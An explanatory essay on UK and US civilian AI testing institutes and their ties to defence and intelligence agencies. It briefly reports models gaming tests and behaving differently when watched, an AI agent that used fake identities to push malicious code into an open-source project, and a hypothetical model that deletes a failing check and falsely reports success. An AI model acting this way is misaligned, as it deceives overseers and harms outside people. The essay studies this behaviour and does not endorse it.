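# Civilian AI safety institutes as a link between safety researchers and the military

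## What the institutes are, and why they might be a middle path

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are civilian government bodies that test the most advanced AI models. Both began in November 2023 under the name "AI Safety Institute" and turned towards national security in 2025. They employ scientists and share what they learn with defence and intelligence agencies.

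That sharing matters to AI safety researchers because armed forces are buying AI, and many of these researchers would like the buyers to know how it fails. Some of them do not want to work for an army, and a civilian institute looks like a way to warn the military without doing so.

### What the testers look for

A general-purpose AI model is a program trained on very large amounts of data to handle many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions, and planning and carrying out a series of steps. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the definition that governments agreed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That definition compares a model with the best ones of the day, so the frontier models of autumn 2023 no longer qualify.

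An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, run before or after its release. In its first months, AISI tested whether models could help with a cyberattack and whether they could supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm as well as for study. It also tested whether models could act alone over many steps in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get around their safeguards through prompting. These tests show only what the testers managed to get a model to do, and the model may be capable of more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

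Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) distinguishes getting a system to try to do what people intend from making sure that the goal it ends up acting on is safe. Neither task determines whether the intentions are good. A drone that reliably attacks whatever its operator selects is well aligned with its operator, which is one reason some alignment researchers avoid working with militaries.

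Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Experts disagree about how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues apply the term only to systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this stricter definition to reserve emergency planning for catastrophes.

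An incident at AISI falls between the two definitions. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how, during a test in July 2026, an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's staff had given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. The strict definition excludes the case because the agent was never beyond human reach, but under the European wording it is at least a warning. The choice of definition matters for budgets because an official who accepts only the strict one can always answer that loss of control has not happened yet.

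### How the two institutes began

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Sunak announced the permanent body on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from his technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a week later during the Bletchley summit. It gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Loss of control was one of four early testing priorities, along with misuse, harm to society and the strength of models' safeguards.

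The department was equally clear that the institute would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) belonged to that department until July 2026, when the prime minister dissolved the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet describes the move. The Cabinet Office is also civilian, but closer to the prime minister. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

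The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced the American institute. It was to be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency, and support duties that President Biden had assigned in an executive order that week. NIST writes measurement methods and voluntary standards for industry, and the institute's tasks were similar. It was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers.

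The American institute was much smaller than the British one. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, against dozens of researchers and around £100 million in Britain, and found that only the British institute had published substantial work on actual evaluations. Both had still recruited well-known people. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human judgments of their answers, joined the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined the British one. The Trump administration renamed the American body CAISI in June 2025 and renamed it again in autumn 2026. Its current mandate is on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

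Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. AISI started with pledges of access that companies had given to Sunak's taskforce, and Time described these pledges in 2024 as voluntary and non-binding. In the US, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, similarly describes leading companies as voluntary partners that want help evaluating their most capable models before release.

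Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies agree because they expect tougher enforcement if they refuse. Companies also learn things about their models that they could not easily find out alone, such as whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon. According to the British founding paper, only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

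### Three meanings of "national security"

"National security" covers at least three groups that do different things with a test result. The armed forces fight wars and buy weapons. Intelligence and cyber agencies spy on foreign states, break into networks and defend their own country's networks. Police forces and the ministries above them deal with crime.

AISI has worked with people from more than one of these groups. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported in 2025 that AISI would study the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, is separate from both ministries, and the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* explainer says that it and the Ministry of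 Defence each have an AI strategy. A researcher with a national-security mandate, meaning an official instruction to study risks such as cyberattack, weapons development or hostile states, can therefore work for years without any contact with soldiers, for example by helping the police through tests of whether a model will produce instructions for fraud.

The line between civilian and military bodies is harder to draw in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) does much the same work as GCHQ, but it belongs to the defense department. A researcher who has resolved never to assist a military body could therefore brief GCHQ, but giving the NSA the same briefing would break that resolution, at least on paper. CAISI is mandated to coordinate with the defense department and the intelligence agencies, and also with the civilian energy and homeland security departments.

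Critics doubt that such distinctions will last. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), from a research group critical of the industry, interprets the Dstl partnership and a run of company deals with defence customers as signs that the British government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. Cooperation on assessing risks is compatible with that reading but does not establish it. AISI's founding paper had already promised that the institute would draw on defence and national-security expertise. Safety researchers also need to know what knowledge the institute passes back to defence, and what the recipients do with it.

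### Join, refuse, or go through a civilian institute

A researcher who wants AI to be safe in military hands can go to work for a defence body. The best reason to do so is that armed forces will use AI whether or not people who study its failures advise them, and without that advice more faults will go undiscovered before the systems enter service. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a related case, calling on researchers to work with military leaders and diplomats and to lead the technical side of arms control, including methods for one state to verify that another is keeping its promises. Researchers could do this without being employed by a defence ministry, but they would have to work regularly with people who are. The idea is also less unpopular among AI specialists than public protests might suggest. In an older survey of 160 AI professionals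 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nearly 40% were neutral about working on Pentagon projects and 38% were positive.

Others refuse. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a project in 2026 to lend engineers to alignment researchers, Mordechai Rorvig objected on the forum where the organisers had advertised it. He argued that militaries are the worst possible actors when it comes to misuse, because they want AI that is dangerous by design. On this view, better alignment makes a better weapon. The organisers could fairly reply that the money was for basic research, and that the Pentagon will build its systems anyway. That would answer the charge that the project was weapons work, but not Rorvig's deeper point about whose purposes the research will eventually serve.

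There is also an institutional case for refusal. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that universities, companies and even individual researchers could become lawful military targets if someone repurposes their work for autonomous weapons. It recommends that civilian institutions keep their personnel, models, infrastructure and funding separate from the military's, and that students and junior researchers join classified work only if they have clearly opted in.

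*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also raises a concern about evaluations. In defence engineering, showing that a system is safe means assuring that it will work as required in a particular mission. The paper argues that AI companies substitute looser, broad tests of a model's capabilities, which helps them place models in surveillance and targeting systems that would not pass established military standards. The objection applies to the civilian institutes too, because they mainly test capabilities. Wählisch observes that companies can cite government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found. An army's procurement officer might mistake such a citation for certification.

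The remaining choice is a civilian institute. Geoffrey Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives the fullest account of why a senior researcher would choose one. He thought that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate on caution despite market pressure to move fast. Few technical people were willing to work close to policy, so one more would make a large difference. He was also uncomfortable with safety work at the companies because it speeds up AI as well as making it safer, although he often accepted the arguments for that tradeoff. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was the better choice.

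Irving still thought so two years later. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave for family reasons, he reports easy access to senior decision makers and many cases in which technical research had shaped important policy choices. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust because, he says, much of it happens behind the scenes. He may also have had a reason to describe the institute favourably, since he was inviting readers to apply for his job.

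More researchers may soon face the decision. In *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories. He was recruiting for LawZero, his own non-profit, and for similar independent efforts, and anyone whose main concern is building safer AI may well prefer such a place. Unlike most non-profits, though, a government institute can offer direct access to ministers and colleagues who are cleared to see secret information about threats.

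### Five conditions

In his essay on why he joined, Irving compares a government institute with a company and does not discuss working for an army. His reasons alone therefore do not show that a researcher can serve national security through AISI or CAISI while staying out of military work. The argument for this middle path succeeds only if five things are true.

1. Entry: researchers can do useful work without joining a military body. Posts count, and so do grants and visiting arrangements, provided that they bring enough access to models to find out something new.
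2. Separation: the work does not become help with weapons or operations. An institute that briefs defence agencies cannot control everything they do with a briefing, but it can control which tasks its own staff accept.
3. Candour: the institute can publish its findings even when they are unwelcome. Wählisch identifies the obvious pressure against this. Testers need access to a company's models, and harsh criticism of the company could cost them that access next time.
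4. Influence: the findings affect what governments and armed forces do. AISI can identify a dangerous capability, Wählisch notes, but it cannot necessarily require a company to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release, so somebody with more power has to act.
5. Agenda: loss of control stays a funded priority. Ministers set the mandate of a public body and a new government can rewrite it, in which case a researcher hired to study one danger may end up studying another.

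Some of these conflict. A private briefing may persuade a general more readily than a public report, so an institute can gain influence by giving up candour. Influence can also weaken separation, because an army that listens to good advice will ask for more, and may next ask for advice about a weapon.

To see how the conditions work together, suppose a researcher named Anna is testing a frontier model before its release. She gives it broken software to repair. In one run out of twenty, the model fails, deletes the check that would have revealed the failure, and reports that the repair is complete. When she removes the hints that it is being tested, the rate doubles.

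The entry condition holds if Anna could make this discovery as a civil servant or grant holder, with proper access to the unreleased model and no defence contract. Suppose the army plans to use the same model to sort its helicopter maintenance records, and the institute sends the army her results and a copy of the test. That is a warning, and it would be equally useful to a hospital. A month later, an officer asks whether Anna could adjust the model so that it stops hiding its failures when it ranks targets for a drone unit. The technical work is almost the same, but it is help with operations, and separation depends on whether she and her institute can decline without penalty.

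The company wants to launch, and a minister has just praised it for investing in the country. The institute passes the test of candour if Anna can publish the one-in-twenty figure and name the model. The hospital won't learn about the figure if she can only brief officials in private.

The finding's influence depends on what people do next. The company might retrain the model, or the army might require a mechanic to check every record the model marks as complete. If the officials only thank her and file the report, the finding has changed nothing, even if the science is good.

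The agenda condition comes up the following year, when Anna asks for money to find out why the model conceals its failures and whether more capable models will do it more skilfully. Her research is about whether people can still tell what their own systems are doing. The institute has to be willing to fund it even though it involves no hacker, bioweapon or hostile state.

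## The UK institute's change of name and its defence partners

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political and military leaders. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. Its scientists would study whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. They would not look into freedom of speech or decide "what counts as bias or discrimination".

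Kyle also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Its first subjects included fraud and AI-generated child sexual abuse images, reports of which had quadrupled in a year. As an example of fraud, Kyle described attackers who imitated bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million.

The UK government's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyberattacks and crime but leaves out loss of control. AISI still covered the subject, though, and went on funding alignment research. Ten days after the press release, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated a warning from Bengio's international report that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

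### What changed in substance

The main loss was the institute's work on bias. In the 2023 founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy in one of the institute's four testing priorities, and had suggested that the institute develop ways to search a model's training data for bias. At the launch, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

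In his letter, Kyle assigned bias to other work in his department, chiefly the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. But he did not suggest that the scheme would test unreleased frontier models, which few others besides AISI can do.

The exclusion of bias is a problem for defence too. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute point out that general-purpose models are markedly less accurate in Arabic than in English, and that Israel's army has nevertheless used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza. A tester could classify that weakness as bias or as a military safety problem. If AISI's staff classify it as bias, they now have a reason not to examine it.

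The meaning of "security" also changed. The 2023 founding paper defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt them or steal from them. AI safety was the broader term and covered deliberate and accidental harms of every kind, including psychological and economic ones. In Munich, security meant protecting the country from hostile states, criminals and perhaps AI itself, which is much broader than the paper's definition of security but a good deal narrower than its definition of safety.

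The timing suggests that American politics may have influenced the choice of word, though Kyle never gave this as a reason. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* notes that the announcement came days after Britain and the United States refused to sign an agreement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had just dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

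### What passes between AISI and its partners

Kyle planned for Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, to help AISI assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier AI. Dual-use knowledge has both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may help someone else design a poison. To judge how dangerous such a model is, a tester has to know which of its answers would work. Defence scientists are among the few people who know this, so Dstl supplies expertise to AISI.

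What Dstl gets back is much less clear. Neither Kyle's speech nor his letter specifies which results it receives, or whether its scientists may use them for anything else.

In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* sought someone to test specialised biological models, including ones that design proteins, and to study whether access controls and monitoring can prevent people from using the models' dangerous abilities. None of the duties involves building a weapon, but the team expected to work more closely with the "security services" over the following year than it ever had, and it counted experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence as an advantage. The post requires Developed Vetting, an extensive background check that usually requires about ten years' residence in Britain. Briefings go to senior officials and "other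 trusted partners", whom the advertisement does not name.

Researchers who worry about helping with weapons have less reason for concern about this partnership than they would about one on drones or targeting. Britain has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so Dstl's legitimate interest in them is defensive. The public still has to trust that the cooperation stays within that field.

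The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps the country defend its networks, has a more visible two-way relationship with AISI. Kyle said the institute's cyber research builds on the centre's expertise. In return, AISI can tell the centre what attackers will soon be able to do. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says experts from the NCSC and "defence science agencies" work closely with AISI to monitor developments and address cyber threats.

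GCHQ also breaks into other countries' networks. A test showing that a model can get through a company's defences helps the people who protect such companies, but it would equally interest colleagues planning an intrusion. Kyle set no public limit on which parts of GCHQ may see the results.

GCHQ's most obvious link to AISI has been through people. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director in autumn 2025. According to the UK government's *Adam Beaumont* page, he worked on understanding AI threats and speeding up the agencies' responsible adoption of AI. Transformer, which broke the news in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, expected the appointment to strengthen AISI's partnerships with British intelligence. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step towards security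 and defence "and away from safety".

Beaumont's own statement was milder. He wanted AISI to build evidence that would let the government act "with proportion and confidence". He stayed for less than a year before returning to GCHQ in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. His replacement was Henry de Zoete, a former prime minister's adviser who had led the institute's creation, so an intelligence background did not become a permanent requirement for the top job. But Beaumont took nearly a year's knowledge of AISI's work back to GCHQ, which could use it without a data-sharing agreement. Other AISI staff also came from the intelligence agencies, as well as from universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

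The vaguest link is with the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a public-private partnership that the government launched in November 2024 to reduce risks "to and from AI" and strengthen the country's cyber defences. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* lists Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast, the Foreign Office, the intelligence agencies and the department AISI then belonged to among the laboratory's members. According to the government's press release, AISI would work "alongside" the laboratory, which could mean joint experiments or an occasional meeting. Neither the press release nor the Turing Institute's description mentions shared staff, models or findings.

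Secrecy was also meant to cover test results. In Munich, Kyle instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and said Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. Practice has since been less strict. In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

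Publication is still the exception at the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published after two years and tests of more than 30 models, AISI acknowledged that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It also says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how to get weapons advice out of a model would help people who want to misuse it. But outsiders cannot tell whether a result was withheld for safety or because it would embarrass a company or a minister.

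### Who checks the AI that soldiers use

The AI Security Institute (AISI) assesses the dangers of commercial models and does not mention military systems in its own list of activities. AISI keeps so much private that outsiders cannot rule out that its staff have examined a military system, but there is no public evidence that they have.

However, the armed forces may well use the same commercial models. In June 2025 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence intended to use AI "from the frontline to the back office", possibly including large language models, the type of system behind chatbots (Pollard, 2025, *Armed Forces*). The ministry has its own rulebook for AI, JSP 936. In a second answer that October, Pollard confirmed that systems the ministry buys must meet the same standards, and give the same level of assurance, as those it builds itself (Pollard,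 2025, *Defence*).

Assurance is more demanding than evaluation. It means showing that a system does what its makers promise and nothing it shouldn't, and that it is lawful and appropriate where people will use it. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) conducted 15 interviews with officials and companies to find out who does this work.

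Karner and colleagues describe a system in which several bodies share the work of checking defence AI. Responsible AI Senior Officers help each part of the armed forces design its own checks under JSP 936. An Experimentation and Trials Unit runs tests in realistic conditions. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre has set up a "Model Arena" in which suppliers compete to demonstrate their models on defence tasks. Contractors do much of the remaining work. One contractor, QinetiQ, tests equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. The intelligence agencies mostly check their own systems, and GCHQ built a tool, Bailo, that keeps a record of each model and takes it through a technical review and a policy review. Karner and colleagues' list of current and potential approaches does not include AISI.

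The division of labour is reassuring for anyone who wants AISI to stay out of operations, but less so for the soldiers. The interviewees found "pockets of excellence" in defence testing generally but called AI assurance in defence nascent and immature. The ministry is also short of specialists and secure computers. One interviewee said colleagues see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" when they would rather be delivering something.

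AISI, as it stands, could not easily fill the gap. Karner and colleagues warn that a national laboratory without an explicit focus on defence may check individual commercial models and miss the faults that appear when someone connects a model to other equipment. A language model that summarises reports accurately can still cause harm if the software around it drops the words "identity unconfirmed" before the summary reaches a commander.

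### The objections from AI Now

Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, criticised the Dstl partnership as soon as Kyle announced it. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which later became AISI, she had led its joint work on AI and cybersecurity with the consulting firm Trail of Bits.

Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, such as weaknesses that hackers could exploit and sensitive training data that an adversary could extract. But she feared that AISI would examine these systems superficially "under the banner of security" and so help clear them for use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation of the kind that safety-critical industries use, well insulated from partnerships with AI companies.

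The press release about the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using its models in public services, and included a warm quotation from Anthropic's chief executive. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, so it does not prove that AISI's testers were lenient with any company. But the same minister was responsible for seeking Anthropic's cooperation and for the people testing its models, and those people depended on the company's goodwill for access to the models.

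Two months later Khlaaf and Myers West published the full argument in *Safety Co-Option*, most of which concerns the United States. The paper starts from the idea that "safe" has no meaning until a society decides how much risk it will accept. It takes its model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. A numerical limit gives engineers a target to design to. Under the strictest grade in the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. On this account, elected bodies and regulators choose the limit, and technical experts measure against it.

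The argument continues that nobody has set such a limit for AI, so the companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own, and have cited a race with China and speculative catastrophes as reasons to tolerate more risk. The point about limits is hard to dispute, but the rest of the argument groups firms that want to sell to the Pentagon with researchers who want those firms to slow down. Bengio, for example, has urged staff to leave those firms, which makes him an awkward fit for a campaign to speed up military AI.

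Khlaaf and Myers West then accuse both groups of using terms from safety engineering while stripping them of their meaning. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's safety framework used safety cases to help set a target, although they are meant to show that a system meets a target set by someone else. Another example is "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI has come to mean coaxing harmful answers out of a model. The paper cites Irving's work on safety cases at AISI in this part of the argument.

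The next step in their argument is the strongest. They object to relying on general tests of ability for a specific job. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, and a test of vehicles in general would be useless to them. Anna's imaginary finding from the previous section has the same limit. It came from software repairs, and the army needs to know how often the model goes wrong on helicopter records when tired mechanics are checking its work. AISI can accept this point, since it has never offered to declare a system safe.

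Khlaaf and Myers West therefore conclude that armed forces which rely on general tests will deploy unsafe and easily hacked systems. Besides Gaza, their main example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was meant to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose models for defence. They argue that the group tested capabilities instead of applying established military methods, and its work ended with a new unit for "rapid" experimentation. They add that AISI has taken a similar approach.

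That comparison is weak. Task Force Lima belonged to the Pentagon and existed to prepare models for military use, whereas AISI has no say in what the Ministry of Defence deploys. For the British case, the paper cites only the press release about the new name and Irving's work on safety cases, and the press release does not suggest that the ministry will treat AISI's results as clearance. The paper does show what would go wrong if it did. JSP 936 formally rules out using the results this way, but a ministry that has too few testers and is eager to adopt AI will be tempted to do so.

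During AISI's test in July 2026, an agent targeted an open-source project. This weakens another part of the argument, that worries about a model's own conduct are largely speculative and a distraction from real hazards. An army would want to know about this incident before giving such an agent access to its networks.

### "From the start"

The government responded to suspicion about the new name by saying that little had changed. Kyle promised in the press release that AISI's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that its "focus from the start has been on security."

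The record supports Hogarth on what the institute tested. Three of the seven members of the taskforce's first advisory board, in September 2023, came from national security: the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced its first published test results, none of which concerned harm to society. By October 2024 the institute still listed effects on society among its priorities, but it described them as manipulation, psychological risks and the quality of AI advice, and no longer included bias. When Kyle excluded bias four months later, he was partly making official a change that had already happened.

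Hogarth's claim is weaker as a description of the institute's original aims. In 2023 the taskforce brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help develop tests of AI's social effects. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts, which shows that this work was part of its focus. Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change is weaker still, because the same press release announced a new team for crime and ruled out work on bias.

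None of this answers Khlaaf's complaint that AISI's tests might be too shallow for military use and too close to the companies. AISI's relationship with GCHQ goes back to 2023, but she did not object that its interest in security was new. The government could address much of her complaint by publishing the terms on which Dstl receives AISI's results, and by having the Ministry of Defence state that an AISI evaluation does not count as assurance under JSP 936.

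## The US taskforce linking civilian testers with defence agencies

AISI deals with its defence partners one at a time, mostly on unpublished terms. Its American counterpart brings its partners together in a single taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), and has published a list of the founding members and the subjects covered. The taskforce was set up on 20 November 2024, two months before Joe Biden left office.

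The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, chairs the taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the defense department joined through the NSA and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. The other founding members were the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Each member was to lend experts and equipment, and together they would design tests, assess risks to national security and stage mock attacks on models.

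The institute was too small to do this alone, and some of the knowledge it needed, such as how to design a nuclear weapon, is secret. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names the ten laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design and engineer America's nuclear weapons. The department that owns them is civilian, but that may be little reassurance to a researcher who has decided against military work.

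The agreements that CAISI announced with three companies in May 2026 give some idea of how a joint test works. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, a company often supplies a version of its model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then find out what the model can do, including things the public version would refuse. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where the questions can draw on secret information.

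### "Conventional military capabilities"

Most of the subjects on the taskforce's list are dangers any government would want to protect its civilians from: nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and damage to critical infrastructure such as power grids. The list also includes "conventional military capabilities". Armies lawfully use conventional weapons such as rifles, missiles, tanks and armed drones, and the United States has more of them than almost any other country.

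NIST does not define the phrase. The taskforce's stated aims include stopping adversaries from misusing American technology, so its members presumably test whether a model would help a hostile state or an armed group fight better. They might ask the model to plan an attack on a defended bridge using a map and a fleet of drones, then compare its plan with one by experienced officers. If the model did well, its maker could restrict such requests, and the army could prepare for opponents who have the same help.

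But the CDAO, whose job is to get such tools into use, would learn from the same score that the model could be a good planning assistant for American officers. A model's skill with drones is a threat if the enemy has a copy but an advantage if the Pentagon does, whereas skill with nerve agents is only a threat to a government that has renounced them. That makes the separation condition, under which an institute's work must not become help with weapons or operations, harder to meet for this subject than for most of the others. Cyberattack is the other difficult case because the NSA both defends networks and breaks into them.

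Little is known about what the taskforce has produced. When NIST updated its notice on 4 May 2026, it reported that participants now came from more than ten agencies, but it did not name the new ones or explain whether it counts the NSA separately from the defense department. It also did not list any tests, assessments or exercises that the members had completed. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, but that figure is for CAISI as a whole. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the work on conventional weapons has produced any results, or even begun.

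### Who was to test what under NSM-25

The taskforce helped carry out National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden had signed four weeks earlier. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as NSM-25 is titled, divided the testing of frontier models according to secrecy. The civilian institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, models' ability to act on their own and, where appropriate, privacy and discrimination.

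Classified tests went to agencies that held the relevant secrets. The NSA was to measure how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The energy department was to handle both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The energy department, the homeland security department and the institute were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks together, in consultation with the defense department.

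In an unclassified cybersecurity test, a model might try to break into a practice network that contains well-known flaws. The NSA could instead build a classified test around a flaw that only it has discovered. That would show more reliably whether the model can find new flaws, but the test would be worth stealing because it would reveal the flaw.

Biden required any agency that tested AI systems to send the results to the civilian institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If another agency found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute was responsible for telling its developer. The institute reported its own findings to the developer, the president's national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies. It also had to send the president a summary at least once a year.

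He also said the institute was not responsible for evaluating AI that the government itself might use for national security, because that job belonged to whichever agency wanted the system. The institute could test whether a model would help a terrorist, but the army would have to test whether the model was fit for its own use. The British government has published nothing as clear about how responsibilities are divided between AISI and the Ministry of Defence.

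The boundary had two weaknesses. Biden's list of subjects for the institute did not mention conventional weapons, but it allowed for "other risks", and within a month the taskforce had used that wording to cover them. The boundary also applied only to the institute's own duties, so a defence agency that received a test result as a warning could still use it to judge how useful the model would be.

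### Trump's replacement

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25, the Biden memorandum, and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). In a *Fact Sheet* published that day, the White House dismissed NSM-25 as outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left soldiers dependent on single suppliers. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

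NSPM-11 is mainly meant to get AI into military and intelligence use faster, but some of its language resembles that of alignment research. According to the fact sheet, fielded systems will be "robust, steerable, controllable". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) adds "reliable" and defines all four terms. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one also copes with conditions outside those it was built for. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and controllable if they can monitor it and correct it when necessary. Agencies must prioritise research on all four properties.

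Controllability in this sense is close to the opposite of loss of control as the European code of practice defines it, so researchers who study loss of control could fairly argue that the Pentagon now needs them. Steerability is closer to alignment and, like alignment, does not make the objectives good.

Trump also directed agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this during an operation. But if a company discovered that its model concealed its own failures, it could not correct the military's copy until officials agreed.

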